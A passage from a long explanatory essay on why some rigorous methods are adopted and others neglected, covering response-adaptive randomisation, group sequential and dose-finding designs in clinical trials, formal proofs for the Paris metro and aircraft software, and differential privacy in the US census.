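| 6 months | 120 | 80 | 5 |
| 12 months | 180 | 20 | 1 |

Even these figures overstate the benefit, because a real rule would shift the odds gradually and sometimes in the wrong direction. Halving the recruitment rate would leave 90 patients who could benefit in the last row, but enrolment would take 40 months instead of 20.

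Two months is a realistic processing time for a well-run trial. In STAMPEDE, a large prostate cancer trial that can drop arms, just over two months passed between freezing the database and ratifying a decision to drop an arm. Wason and colleagues call this impressively quick.

Adaptive designs can still help when outcomes are delayed. TAILoR, a trial of three doses of a drug for insulin resistance in people with HIV, measured its outcome at 24 weeks and planned to recruit 336 patients over 28 months. About 66 patients would enrol while the last results from the first half came in, leaving about 100 whose allocation could be based on those results. In simulations, Wason and colleagues found that dropping arms still brought a substantial advantage.

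Investigators can also adapt treatment assignment using an earlier outcome, such as tumour shrinkage instead of survival. This helps only if the early outcome predicts the later one under every treatment in the trial. If it doesn't, the trial may assign more patients to a drug that shrinks tumours quickly but does not help them live longer.

### Building a trial with six patients per stage

StratosPHere 2, the trial of two drugs for an inherited lung disease, shows how much work remains after a team has chosen a rule for assigning patients. In *Implementing Response-Adaptive Randomisation in Stratified Rare-disease Trials*, Das, Deliu and colleagues (2024) describe how they prepared the trial. Patients are divided into two groups by type of mutation, and each group is in effect a separate trial of about 20 people, who enter in stages of six, six and eight. The first stage assigns two patients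 to each drug and two to placebo, and the results of each stage determine the odds of receiving each treatment in the next.

With so few patients, the actual split can differ widely from the intended odds. If an arm has a 10% chance of getting each of 20 patients, it will get none 12% of the time. The team therefore converts the odds into whole numbers of patients. It then has to decide, for example, whether odds of 50%, 40% and 10% in a stage of six should become 3:2:1 or 3:3:0. The team wrote a rule for this, which improved the trial's error rates in simulations.

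But exact numbers can make assignments predictable. If a stage must have a 3:2:1 split, anyone who can see the first five assignments knows the sixth, so the trial depends on its blinding. Until the trial ends, the team also keeps secret how low a drug's odds must fall before it is dropped in the third stage.

Missing outcomes also matter more than usual. Losing one sample from a stage of six removes a sixth of the new evidence. Das and colleagues had to decide when to adapt despite missing data and when to keep allocation balanced. They knew of no earlier work on the question, so they simulated the trial with different amounts of missing data.

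The disease does make it easier to wait for results. The team expected to recruit about one patient a month and measures the outcome after eight weeks, so only about two patients would arrive while it waited for a stage's last result.

Larger trials have different problems. The randomisation system must accept new odds without error, and no open-source package for RAR can do this in a live trial. Drug supplies must also match the new odds. If the odds move from 1:1 to 3:1, a hospital expecting 40 more patients needs about 30 courses of the favoured drug instead of 20, and a pharmacist who notices the larger orders can guess that the odds have shifted towards that drug. Wason and colleagues believe that adaptive trials need more money and staff, but say that nobody has properly measured how much more. In their experience, more than two interim analyses are rarely worthwhile unless the trial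 is very long or adds new arms. Most theoretical work on RAR assumes far more frequent updates.

### What trialists say holds them back

In 2011, Legocki and colleagues surveyed 53 people who were helping to design adaptive trials for neurological emergencies, and held small group discussions with some of them. The respondents were 22 academic clinicians, 5 academic statisticians, 6 consultant statisticians and 20 others, mostly government officials. They rated the ethical advantages and disadvantages of adaptive trials for patients, researchers and society.

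The two groups of statisticians disagreed most sharply, giving opposite answers on five of the six ratings. The consultants saw clear ethical advantages and almost no disadvantages, while the academics doubted the advantages and saw probable or definite disadvantages for patients. One academic predicted that informed consent would be "a mess". Clinicians were closer to the consultants, though one worried that a trial that stopped early would lose the funding for its staff.

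Legocki and colleagues suggest that the consultants had more experience with these designs, while the academics knew more about the daily problems of running trials. The consultants may also have been defending their own line of work. The survey included only 11 statisticians, too few to show what the profession thinks. About ten respondents were also investigators on the project, and the questions covered frequent interim analyses as well as RAR.

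Other accounts give more practical reasons. Wilson and colleagues list complexity, cost, the need for simulation, a lack of practical knowledge and continuing controversy. Drug companies complain about the extra justification that regulators demand. These stated reasons are all plausible, but nobody has shown how much each one reduces the use of RAR. One could test this by comparing similar research groups with and without suitable software and statisticians. The American centres behind many RAR trials have that expertise, but they also employ some of the method's strongest advocates.

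The case that delay helps make RAR rare is stronger, because anyone can check the arithmetic and delay led Immunotace's investigators to abandon an adaptive design. The need for clean data, quick analysis and secrecy can't explain why RAR is rarer than group sequential designs, which have the same needs. The burdens particular to RAR are changing the odds of getting each treatment in a live system, explaining those odds to patients and justifying them to a committee.

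### What a reader has to trust

A doctor can check the main result of an ordinary trial with a calculator. In EPIC-HR, for example, the doctor can calculate the difference between the arms and its margin of error from the size of each arm and the share of its patients who were hospitalised or died. The doctor still has to trust that the investigators randomised properly and recorded the outcomes honestly.

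With RAR, the same calculation can give the wrong answer. In the earlier example, the pooled totals showed a benefit of about five points for a useless treatment. To accept the correct answer, the reader must trust the adjustment for time, the simulations behind the significance threshold, the software that set the odds and the secrecy of the interim results. The Cambridge workshop paper acknowledges that some adaptations make it harder for readers to interpret a trial independently.

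Such a reader can reasonably be less persuaded, even when the analysis is valid. Suppose a trial has 80% power and a 2.5% chance of a false positive. A positive result is then 32 times as likely if the treatment works as if it doesn't. Suppose the reader also thinks there is a one in ten chance that something went wrong unnoticed, in which case the trial would come out positive half the time whether or not the treatment works. The ratio falls to about 11. For a doctor who initially thinks one in ten such treatments work, a positive result would raise confidence in this one to 78% without that concern and 54% with it.

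Every trial leaves some doubt of this kind, but a design that few readers understand leaves more, and enrolling more patients does not remove it. Few reports of RAR trials give the allocation odds used in each period. Investigators can reduce the doubt by publishing these odds, the results for each period and the code for the allocation rule. Readers could then at least check whether the treatment did better among patients who joined at the same time.

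## Sequential methods that clinical trials did adopt

Group sequential designs share many of the practical demands of response-adaptive randomisation (RAR), yet they are the most common adaptive designs. *Reporting and communication of sample size calculations in adaptive clinical trials* covers 265 adaptive trials, of which 169 were group sequential and one used RAR. Another 61 combined several adaptations, so a few more may have included RAR. For decades, most dose-finding trials in cancer used a crude rule that statisticians knew how to improve. RAR has been most successful in a few large platform trials.

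### How repeated looks create false positives

Suppose investigators test a useless treatment at the 5% level halfway through a trial and again at the end, and will declare success if either test is positive. Their risk of a false positive is about 8%. The risk is below 10% because the final test includes the patients from the first one. *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* (Pocock, 1978) gives the risk for more tests at equal intervals as 14% with five, 19% with ten and 37% with a hundred. The risk approaches 100% as the number of tests increases without limit.

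The remedy is a stricter threshold at each look. James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis* describes how McPherson calculated that, with ten looks, a threshold of 1.07% brings the overall risk back to 5%. Pocock built a general design on this idea, with the same threshold every time. In 1979 Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed a threshold that starts very high and falls. For five looks, their threshold at look k, in standard errors, is

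cₖ = 2.04 × √(5/k)

| Look | Pocock | O'Brien–Fleming | p-value needed under O'Brien–Fleming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.41 | 4.56 | 0.000005 |
| 2 | 2.41 | 3.23 | 0.001 |
| 3 | 2.41 | 2.63 | 0.008 |
| 4 | 2.41 | 2.28 | 0.02 |
| 5 | 2.41 | 2.04 | 0.04 |

DeMets and Lan (1994), in *Interim Analysis*, explain how to derive the constants. Each new group of patients gives its own comparison of the arms, and the statistic at look k is the sum of the first k comparisons divided by √k. A statistician can therefore calculate the chance that a useless treatment first crosses the threshold at each look, and set the constant so that these chances add up to 5%. The calculation treats each comparison as normally distributed, which is a good approximation in a large trial with fixed odds.

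Pocock illustrated his method with a trial of two drug combinations for lymphoma. By the fifth look, 23 of 67 patients on one combination and 31 of 59 on the other had responded, a difference of 2.06 standard errors. That result is inconclusive under Pocock's boundary, but it would be significant under an ordinary test and, narrowly, under O'Brien and Fleming's boundary. The last threshold of O'Brien and Fleming's boundary is so close to the usual 1.96 standard errors that investigators who adopt it need hardly any extra patients and lose very little if the trial runs to its planned end.

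### How group sequential designs became routine

Investigators were looking at interim results long before they had a valid way to do it. Pocock reported a survey of 40 randomised cancer trials registered between 1972 and 1975. In 33 of them, the investigators had analysed results during the trial, usually every four to six months to fit the organisers' regular meetings. Of the 38 who answered a question about stopping rules, 22 had none. A group sequential design let these investigators keep analysing results at their regular meetings and gave them a threshold for stopping the trial.

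The sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald published in 1945, never became common in clinical trials. It compares two hypotheses after every observation and stops once the evidence favours one of them strongly enough. Manufacturers used it for quality control during the Second World War, and in 1948 Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved that, if either hypothesis is true, no other test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average. *Trial Sequential Analysis in systematic reviews with meta-analysis* suggests that clinical trials rarely used it possibly because a trial might never reach a decision if the true effect lay between the two hypotheses. Pocock argued that such methods didn't suit cancer trials because they assumed instant outcomes and constant monitoring of the data, whereas outcomes took months and the statisticians were busy. He knew of no cancer trial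 that had successfully used a formal sequential design.

The Beta-Blocker Heart Attack Trial became the best-known early test of the group sequential approach. It compared propranolol with placebo in 3,837 patients who had survived a heart attack. The monitoring board planned seven meetings and adopted O'Brien and Fleming's stopping boundary before their paper was published. At the sixth meeting, the difference in deaths reached 2.82 standard errors, against a threshold of 2.23. The board debated whether to continue in order to learn the drug's effect beyond three years, but ended the trial almost a year early.

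Critics pointed out afterwards that the board had not followed the theory exactly. It met when members' calendars allowed, and not after equal numbers of deaths. DeMets and his colleague Gordon Lan responded by changing the theory. Their alpha spending function sets how much of the 5% risk investigators may use up by the time they have a fraction t of the planned data. A version that resembles O'Brien and Fleming's boundary is

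α(t) = 2 − 2Φ(1.96/√t)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. At the halfway point the trial may have used 0.56 of its five percentage points, and at three quarters, 2.4. If the board first meets at the halfway point, it needs a p-value below 0.0056 to stop. The protocol has to fix only the function, not the number or dates of the meetings.

This freedom might tempt a board to schedule an extra look when the result is close to the threshold. DeMets and Lan cite a study of how much harm this could do at worst. In principle it can double the error rate, but with the usual functions it does little more harm than chance variation in the timing of meetings. The freedom was useful in a trial of drugs for irregular heartbeat, which the monitoring board stopped early because the drugs were unexpectedly harmful. By then the trial had recorded less than 10% of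 the deaths and other events its planners expected.

Institutions were also ready for the method. In the Greenberg Report, finished in 1967, a committee advising the US National Heart Institute held that a trial should last no longer than necessary. The report led to independent monitoring committees. The University of Wisconsin later distributed *Programs for Computing Group Sequential Boundaries Using the Lan-DeMets Method*. Regulators mostly reinforced an existing practice, since the heart attack trial began twenty years before they agreed on their 1998 statistics guideline. They also helped spread the monitoring committees. *Data monitoring committees* reports that these became more common in Germany after a European guideline on them took effect.

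Stopping a trial early can benefit both sponsors and patients, as a recent stroke trial in Brazil shows. *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials* (Ciolino, Kaizer and Bonner, 2023) reports that the investigators planned to enroll 690 patients, with a first interim analysis after a quarter of them. The p-value at that analysis was 0.004, below the threshold of 0.0125, so they stopped after enrolling 221. The estimated benefit of removing the clot mechanically barely changed when the last patients' results came in. Early stopping is also common where group sequential designs are well established. In *A systematic review of randomised controlled trials*, which covers heart disease, 29 of 43 group sequential trials ended early, 14 of them because the treatment worked.

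### Dose-finding and the long life of the 3+3 rule

Phase I cancer trials usually look for the maximum tolerated dose, the highest dose that is acceptably safe. Most use the 3+3 rule, which needs no statistician. *Phase I clinical trial designs in oncology* (Li, Zhou and Yan, 2024) describes the steps. Doctors give three patients a low dose. If none has a serious side effect, the next three get a higher dose. If one does, three more patients get the same dose. Once two or more patients at a dose have serious side effects, doctors return to the next lower dose and treat more patients until six have received it. If no more than one of those six has a serious side effect, that dose is the maximum tolerated dose.

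Groups of three or six patients are too small to decide this reliably. Suppose a drug has five dose levels that each harm only 10% of patients. The chance of climbing past any one of them is

0.9³ + 3 × 0.1 × 0.9² × 0.9³ = 0.91

so the chance of climbing past all five is 0.91⁵, or about 61%. In the other 39% of trials the doctors stop at a dose that is too low. The rule can also err in the dangerous direction, since it climbs past a dose that harms half of all patients 17% of the time.

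In 1990 John O'Quigley, Margaret Pepe and Lloyd Fisher published the continual reassessment method, which learns from every patient in the trial instead of only the latest group. Before the trial, the team guesses the risk sⱼ at each dose j. A common model then assumes that the true risk is

pⱼ = sⱼᵇ

and estimates b from all the results so far. A single number raises or lowers the whole curve, so patients at one dose also provide information about the others. The next patient gets the dose whose estimated risk is closest to the target.

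Suppose the target is 20%, and nine patients have been treated, three at each of three doses. None of the patients at doses 1 or 2 had a serious side effect, but two of the three at dose 3 did. The table shows the estimates that fit the data best.

| | Dose 1 | Dose 2 | Dose 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial guess | 5% | 12% | 25% |
| After nine patients | 8% | 17% | 32% |
| After three more at dose 2, all without serious side effects | 5% | 12% | 26% |

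After nine patients, both methods assign the next patients to dose 2. After three more patients, the 3+3 rule selects dose 2 as the maximum tolerated dose and the trial ends. The continual reassessment method now estimates that dose 3 is slightly closer to the target, so it tries dose 3 again, allowing for the chance that two bad outcomes in three patients were bad luck.

Burnett and colleagues report that in many simulation studies, the continual reassessment method picks the correct dose more often than 3+3 and treats more patients at or near it. In the 37-patient cancer trial that they describe, the team later reclassified the first serious side effect as a milder one. They re-estimated the risks, continued the trial, and recommended a higher dose than they would have otherwise. The trial also moved through ten very low doses with far fewer patients than 3+3 would have needed. That saving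 is little evidence for the model itself, because it came from an opening stage that treated one patient at a time before the team started using the model.

Dose-finding practice in phase I cancer trials changed little over thirty years. Li and colleagues cite reviews in which methods based on a statistical model accounted for 1.6% of these trials from 1991 to 2006 and about 8% from 2014 to 2019. In their own sample of trials published from 2020 to 2022, 74% still used 3+3. Meanwhile, statisticians have published 491 papers proposing new dose-finding designs since 1990, more than 60% of them based on an explicit model of the dose curve, according to *Evaluating Early‐Stage Oncology Clinical Trial Designs in the Era of Project Optimus* (Riviere, Andrillon and colleagues, 2026).

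As with RAR, the obstacles are that a team has to simulate the design in advance with a trained statistician and that doctors may see the model as a black box. But dose-finding trials seldom randomise, don't test for efficacy at the 5% level and raise no dispute about equipoise. A better method can evidently remain rare for decades even when the statistical and ethical objections to RAR don't apply.

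### Project Optimus and a simpler rival

The FDA launched Project Optimus in 2021 to change how companies choose cancer doses, and issued guidance in 2024. With older chemotherapy, doctors assumed that more of the drug would kill more of the tumour. Many newer drugs reach their full effect at lower doses, so the highest tolerable dose may add only side effects. The FDA therefore asks companies to weigh benefit as well as harm and, where appropriate, to compare at least two doses in a randomised trial. This goes beyond choosing between 3+3 and the continual reassessment method, since the standard forms of both use only data on side effects. Thall, Garrett-Mayer and colleagues agree in *Current issues in dose-finding designs* (2024) that conventional phase I designs cannot reliably identify safe and effective doses.

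Bayesian designs have become more common in recent protocols. Riviere and colleagues cite a review of industry trials from 2021 to 2024 in which 40% used 3+3 and 32% used the Bayesian optimal interval design (BOIN). OncoDaily's *Impact of FDA Project Optimus Guidance on Design of Early-Phase Clinical Trials* quotes one of the review's authors as saying that it covered 367 trials, that the share with Bayesian designs rose from 48% to 75%, and that 30% had a plan for optimising the dose. In Targeted Oncology's *FDA's Project Optimus Drives Increased Dose Optimization in Early Trials* (2025), another author says that under 20% had such a plan in 2021 and "the vast majority" did in 2024. Both accounts can be right only if the review included relatively few protocols from 2024.

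In *Assessing the reporting quality of early phase dose-finding trial protocols*, 72% of 58 cancer protocols still used fixed rules such as 3+3, so the figures above don't show that 3+3 has nearly disappeared. The 74% comes from published results of trials designed years earlier, including academic trials.

BOIN is the method that gained wide use, and in practice it works much like 3+3, the rule it replaces. A statistician calculates two cut-offs before the trial. For a target risk of 30%, doctors raise the dose if at most about 24% of the patients at the current dose have had serious side effects, lower it if at least 36% have, and otherwise keep it the same. With three patients at a dose, they raise it if none has had serious side effects, keep it if one has, and lower it if two or more have, just as under 3+3. Unlike 3+3, BOIN lets the trial return to a dose it has left, and it uses all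 the results at the current dose, however many patients there are. *An overview of the BOIN design and its current extensions* (Ananthakrishnan, Lin and colleagues, 2022) describes the method as Bayesian in its foundations but simple to operate, with accessible software.

In 2021 the FDA also designated BOIN as fit for purpose for finding the maximum tolerated dose. Its use then increased, but Riviere and colleagues caution that nobody can separate the effect of the designation from that of the software. The timing suggests that official approval helped, since simulations had favoured alternatives to 3+3 for decades without much effect on practice.

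### I-SPY 2 and REMAP-CAP

I-SPY 2 and REMAP-CAP are the best-known trials to have used RAR routinely. I-SPY 2 began in 2010 and tests drugs for high-risk breast cancer before surgery. Its main outcome is whether any invasive cancer remains at surgery about six months later. The investigators sorted tumours into eight subtypes. Within each subtype, they gave a fixed share of patients standard treatment and assigned the others more often to drugs that seemed more likely to beat it. Their model also used scans taken during treatment, so they didn't have to wait six months for every result. A drug "graduated" when, for some group of subtypes, its predicted chance of success in a 300-patient phase III trial was at least 85%.

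One early graduate of I-SPY 2 was a combination of veliparib and carboplatin. In 2016 the investigators estimated that it cleared 51% of triple-negative tumours, a hard-to-treat subtype, compared with 26% on standard treatment. In a later phase III trial of 634 patients, the response rate was 53% when both drugs were added to chemotherapy, 58% when only carboplatin was added and 31% when neither was. The combination worked, but veliparib contributed nothing. I-SPY 2 could not have discovered this, even with fixed randomisation odds, because it had no arm with carboplatin alone. Another graduate, pembrolizumab, succeeded in phase III and won FDA approval for early triple-negative breast cancer.

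REMAP-CAP enrols people with severe pneumonia, mostly in intensive care. It groups treatments into domains, such as antibiotics or steroids, and a patient can be in several domains at once. Within each domain, a Bayesian model updates the odds of being assigned each treatment according to how likely that treatment is to be the best. The organisers started the trial before the COVID-19 pandemic and had planned for one, so they could add COVID-19 treatments quickly. In early 2021 they reported that 28% of critically ill patients given tocilizumab, an arthritis drug, died in hospital, compared with 36% of those given no such drug. Earlier trials of tocilizumab had been inconclusive.

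Academic doctors led both I-SPY 2 and REMAP-CAP through standing hospital networks. I-SPY 2 combined public, charitable and company money, while REMAP-CAP relied mainly on public funders in several countries. Donald Berry designed I-SPY 2 with the surgeon Laura Esserman, and his company Berry Consultants worked on REMAP-CAP. Both trials studied serious diseases that had many candidate treatments and a useful outcome doctors could measure within months or weeks. Wilson and colleagues found a similar pattern across the 11 platform trials that planned RAR. All were Bayesian, at least nine were unblinded, and eight concerned cancer or infection.

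A platform trial also changes the effect of adaptation. Viele points out that if each treatment stays in the trial until its question is answered, and the platform has no overall limit on patients, raising the probability that patients are assigned to a treatment may not increase the total number who receive it. It may only answer the question sooner, which is valuable to a company with a promising drug.

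### RECOVERY, with fixed odds

RECOVERY, the British trial of treatments for people in hospital with COVID-19, was also a platform trial, but it kept the odds of being assigned to each treatment fixed. It enrolled its first patient on 19 March 2020, and less than three months later its investigators announced that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, saved lives. Within 28 days, 22.9% of the 2,104 patients assigned to dexamethasone had died, compared with 25.7% of the 4,321 on usual care. Among patients on ventilators, the figures were 29.3% and 41.4%. The trial also showed that hydroxychloroquine, which doctors in many countries were prescribing, did not reduce deaths.

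REMAP-CAP was testing another steroid, hydrocortisone, at the same time. It had about 400 COVID-19 patients in that comparison when the RECOVERY result came out. Its investigators then stopped randomising because they could no longer justify withholding steroids. Their model gave a 93% probability that a fixed course of hydrocortisone helped, which was below their threshold. RECOVERY reached a result first because it was so large. Publicly funded organisers ran it in 176 hospitals of a national health service, with short forms and a simple question.

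Adapting the randomization odds would probably have helped few of RECOVERY's early patients, because the first 28-day outcomes arrived in mid-April, about a week after daily deaths in English hospitals had peaked. However, REMAP-CAP was the first of the two trials to report a benefit from tocilizumab. RECOVERY confirmed it about a month later in more than 4,000 patients, many of them less severely ill; 31% died with the drug and 35% without it. It is hard to say how much response-adaptive randomization (RAR) contributed to REMAP-CAP's success, because its shared control group, frequent analyses and existing network would have helped with fixed odds too.

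### What separates the adopted methods from the neglected ones

The table compares the methods on five points. It combines the two improved dose-finding methods where they are alike.

| | Group sequential | Continual reassessment and BOIN | RAR in platform trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gains | Sponsors, trial patients and later patients | Trial patients, and later patients if the dose is better | Trial patients and makers of promising drugs |
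| Error control | Proved, using a normal approximation | Proved only for the long run, simulated for small trials | Mostly simulated |
| Change to practice | A threshold for a committee that already meets | A new model for continual reassessment, a simple table for BOIN | A live randomisation system and a hospital network |
| Who pays for failure | Few people, if no threshold is crossed | Patients given the wrong dose | Funders and investigators, if readers distrust the result |
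| Outside push | Mainly reinforcement of existing practice | FDA support from 2021 | The pandemic for REMAP-CAP, none for I-SPY 2 |

A mathematical proof is not enough to get a method adopted. Wald's test had one of the strongest optimality theorems in statistics, but trialists chose group sequential designs, which were less efficient but fitted their meeting schedules. A proof is not always necessary either, since the 3+3 rule spread with no guarantee, and BOIN and REMAP-CAP rely heavily on simulation. A proof of error control probably matters more in confirmatory trials, where regulators want one.

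Unfamiliar Bayesian mathematics can't be the main barrier either. The MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas has used a Bayesian stopping method in over 50 phase II trials since 2017, according to *Bayesian Optimal Phase II design with optimised stopping boundaries and response-adaptive randomisation* (Fitchett, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2025). The method keeps patients' odds of assignment to each arm equal. Its original version had only one arm, so many of those trials could not have used RAR anyway, but their investigators did accept Bayesian decision rules.

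How much a method disturbs existing practice better explains whether trials adopted it. The best evidence is the contrast between the continual reassessment method and BOIN. Both serve the same goal, and Li and colleagues report that designs like BOIN perform about as well as fully model-based ones. Yet BOIN, which is 25 years younger and much easier to run, became far more popular in recent industry trials. The comparison is confounded because BOIN also had the FDA's designation.

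The consequences of failure may matter as well. If a group sequential trial never crosses its boundary, the investigators still get almost the same result as they would from an ordinary trial. An RAR trial that goes wrong can leave them with too few patients in one arm and an analysis that readers dispute. When a 3+3 trial selects a poor dose, the consequences fall mostly on later patients, and doctors may not notice them for years. Project Optimus shifts some of those consequences to the company, which now has to defend its dose before approval.

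A crisis can speed adoption, but the pandemic did not particularly favour response-adaptive randomisation, since the RECOVERY trial succeeded with fixed randomisation probabilities. I-SPY 2 was set up without a crisis, and it had committed leaders, experienced statisticians and money for a lasting network. Other groups may have had the same advantages and failed without anyone reporting it.

These cases are too few to settle which explanation is right. There are six methods here, counting Wald's test and RAR in ordinary trials separately, and five possible explanations. If a coin flip decided whether each explanation applied to each method, there would still be a 44% chance that at least one explanation matched the record of adoption in five or more of the six cases. Classifying the methods after learning which ones succeeded, as in the table, makes a false match even more likely.

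## Mathematical guarantees that other institutions accepted: trains, aircraft and the census

Institutions outside medicine have also had to decide whether to accept mathematical guarantees. Since 1998 Paris has run driverless metro trains on software that engineers proved to meet its specification, the precise statement of what it must do. Aircraft makers may replace some tests with such proofs. The US Census Bureau published the 2020 census using a method that provably limits how much the figures reveal about any one person, but its parent department banned the method in 2026.

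### Trains: the B method on Paris line 14

On line 14 of the Paris Métro, software controls how far each train may travel and when it must brake. RATP, the public company that runs the network, had earlier had trouble with SACEM, a driver-assistance system on a commuter line. SACEM's engineers wrote the program first and tried to prove it correct afterwards. *Method B for the specification and realization of proven software* (Valancogne, 2012) attributes the railways' adoption of the B method to that experience and to heavy investment by RATP, the national railway and a public research institute.

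In the B method, which Jean-Raymond Abrial devised, engineers start with a short mathematical model and prove the program while they build it. The model includes an invariant, a statement that must always be true. For every operation, they have to prove that

invariant true before, and conditions for the operation met ⇒ invariant true after

Suppose a train may travel up to a point L metres along the track, and the rear of the train ahead is at R. The invariant is L ≤ R. An operation moves L forward by 50 metres only if L + 50 ≤ R. The proof that this operation preserves the invariant is trivial, but it covers every possible pair of positions, while a test covers one. The proof doesn't cover a train ahead that rolls backwards and reduces R, unless the engineers included that in the model.

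The engineers then add detail in stages and prove that each stage agrees with the one before, until a tool can translate the result into ordinary code. For line 14, more than 110,000 lines of B became 86,000 lines of Ada code. Abrial later reported that this took 27,800 proofs. A computer found about 92% of them, and people put in about seven months of work guiding it through the rest.

For the safety-critical software, the builders dropped unit tests, which check each small piece of a program separately. They still tested the system as a whole, because the proofs could not show that the first model matched what RATP wanted. The proofs also could not rule out hardware faults, so the computers attached a check code to critical values to detect corruption.

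RATP's engineers were the main people to convince, and they had helped to develop the method. CLEARSY's *Extension of Line 14 of the Paris Metro* (2024) quotes one of them, Claude Hennebert, as saying in 1998 that the software was "almost perfect the first time". CLEARSY, which sells the main software tool for B, also credits the method with over 25 years of reliable service on the line. But Siemens Mobility's *Metro line 14 in Paris* describes moving the line to a newer control system, so those years involved more than one program. Siemens, which took over the original builder, found B no more expensive than conventional methods and cheaper over the whole process.

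### Aircraft: proofs in place of some tests

Aircraft manufacturers follow DO-178, a standard that lists what they must show about their software and what evidence is acceptable. *Testing or Formal Verification* (Moy and Ledinot, 2013) says that projects can spend up to seven times as much on verification as on other development work. The version of DO-178 in force from 1992 let manufacturers add proofs to their tests but gave no clear way to replace tests with proofs. *Proposed Formal Methods Supplement for RTCA DO 178C* (2011) quotes a user's complaint that there were no objective criteria for judging a project that relied on proofs.

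Airbus went ahead anyway and negotiated with the certification authorities case by case. In late 2011 a revised standard, DO-178C, came out with a supplement on formal methods, DO-333, which contains guidance on how proofs can replace tests. Brown, Delseny and colleagues from Airbus, NASA, an engine-controls company and a French research laboratory describe how a working group drafted this guidance. The group included members from Airbus and Dassault, the two manufacturers with the best-known results. The European regulator, EASA, recognises the supplement in *AMC 20-115D*.

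Engineers who rely on tests must measure which parts of the code the tests have run. A part that no test has run may point to a missing test, a missing requirement or code that nobody asked for. A proof does not run the code, so DO-333 replaces this measurement with four other tasks.

| Possible gap | What engineers do when they use proofs |
|---|---|
| A requirement without full evidence | Prove it for all inputs, and justify every assumption, such as the range of a sensor |
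| An incomplete set of requirements | Check that every input has a specified output, then review the set by hand |
| An unintended link between an input and an output | Compare the flow of data in the code with the design |
| Code that serves no requirement | Look for it by review or other non-formal analysis |

Airbus used a technique called unit proof for parts of the critical software on the A380, the A350 and the A400M. An engineer writes a contract for each function. For a function that limits a control surface to 30 degrees, the contract might be that the output equals the input between −30 and 30, and otherwise equals the nearer limit. A tool then tries to prove that the code meets the contract. The engineers also check that compilation, the translation into machine instructions, preserves what they proved. They still test timing, hardware and how the parts work together.

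Moy and Ledinot report that unit proof takes less effort overall than unit testing, mainly because engineers can rerun the proofs after each change. At Dassault, the time saved by proof depended on this repetition. Engineers used to spend about a month per software release checking by hand that abnormal inputs could not break the flight-control software of the company's Falcon jets. Setting up an automatic proof also took about a month, so it saved no time on the first release. It then saved about a month on each later release, until a major change to the algorithms forced an expert to revise the setup.

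Proofs can also improve performance. *Software is Infrastructure* (Bernardi, Francalanza and colleagues, 2025) reports that CompCert, a compiler with a proof of correctness, cut the worst-case running time of some Airbus software by 12%.

There seems to be no public count of manufacturers that use DO-333. The trade magazine Military Embedded Systems refers to "a few pioneers since the 1990s". NASA's *DO-333 Case Studies* predicted that companies would need more guidance than the supplement gave, and NASA paid Boeing and Rockwell Collins to write some. Most of the favourable evidence comes from companies that use or sell the tools.

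Moy and Ledinot also point out that errors in software in service tend to lie in the requirements rather than the code. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after software repeatedly pushed their noses down because of wrong readings from a single sensor. The software was doing what Boeing had designed it to do, so a proof that the code met its requirements would not have prevented the crashes.

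### The dispute over proofs that nobody reads

In 1979 Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* that proofs would never make people trust software. They wrote that mathematicians trust a theorem because colleagues read the proof, explain it to each other and use the result, which exposes mistakes. They argued that nobody will do this for proofs about programs, because they are too long and dull. Programs also change constantly, and each change requires a new proof. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra called an early version of the article "a political pamphlet from the middle ages". Other defenders of verification replied that a machine can check the steps that people won't read.

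Line 14 partly supports both sides. The B text was longer than the program it produced, much as the critics would have expected. But RATP accepted the software without any community of mathematicians having discussed its 27,800 proofs. Its engineers could rely on a proof tool and concentrate on the specification. Tools that rerun proofs, and now AI models that write them, have also weakened the objection that software constantly changes.

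In *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988), the philosopher James Fetzer raised a different objection. He argued that a proof applies to an abstract program, and that only observation can establish how the physical machine that stops the train behaves. Ten computer scientists wrote to the journal to call the article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous". Fetzer was right about what a proof covers, and rail and aircraft engineers therefore also use check codes to guard against hardware faults and test the complete system. The proofs are still useful because they rule out a large class of mistakes.

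The sociologist Donald MacKenzie told the history of these arguments in *Mechanizing Proof* (2001). In 1987 he and two colleagues predicted that a court would one day have to rule on what counts as a mathematical proof. That almost happened with VIPER, a microprocessor that Britain's Ministry of Defence developed for safety-critical uses and promoted as having a proven design. Charter Technologies, which had licensed the chip, sued the ministry for misrepresentation in 1991. Reviewers working for NASA had concluded that the formal proof was only partial and did not extend down to the circuits. Charter went out of business before the court heard the case. Nobody had agreed beforehand what had to be proved for a chip to count as "proven", whereas DO-333 specifies much of this for aircraft software.

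### Why the Census Bureau added noise

US law requires the Census Bureau to keep each person's answers confidential, but detailed tables can reveal them. Suppose one man and two women live on a block. If the tables give an average age of 40 for all three and 30 for the women, the man must be 3 × 40 − 2 × 30 = 60 years old. With enough tables, a computer can work out many people's answers at once.

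From 1990 to 2010 the Bureau's main privacy protection was swapping, which exchanges the records of similar households in nearby places. Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *“Data Privacy” Concerns Could Mean Less Race and Ethnicity Data* (2026) reports that an internal test later suggested outsiders could identify more than 52 million people in the 2010 census by linking records to commercial data. That is about 17% of the population. The demographers Steven Ruggles and David Van Riper disputed how much the test showed, because random guesses would have matched a similar share of people's ages and sexes.

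For 2020 the Bureau chose differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's record can affect the published results. A method M has this property if

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

for every set S of possible results and every two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's record. A smaller ε means more privacy. The limit holds whatever else an attacker knows.

Suppose seven people over 80 live on a block, and ε is 0.69, so that e^ε is 2. The Bureau adds a random whole number to the count before publishing it. Zero is the most likely number, and the probability halves with each step away from zero. The table compares the chance of each published count for this block with the chance if one of the seven were missing.

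| Published count | Chance if the true count is 7 | Chance if the true count is 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1/12 | 1/6 |
| 6 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| 7 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| 8 | 1/6 | 1/12 |
| 9 | 1/12 | 1/24 |

Adding one person to the count or removing them can at most double the probability of any result. An attacker who thought there was a 50% chance that a particular person was in the count therefore can't become more than 67% sure of it from this figure.

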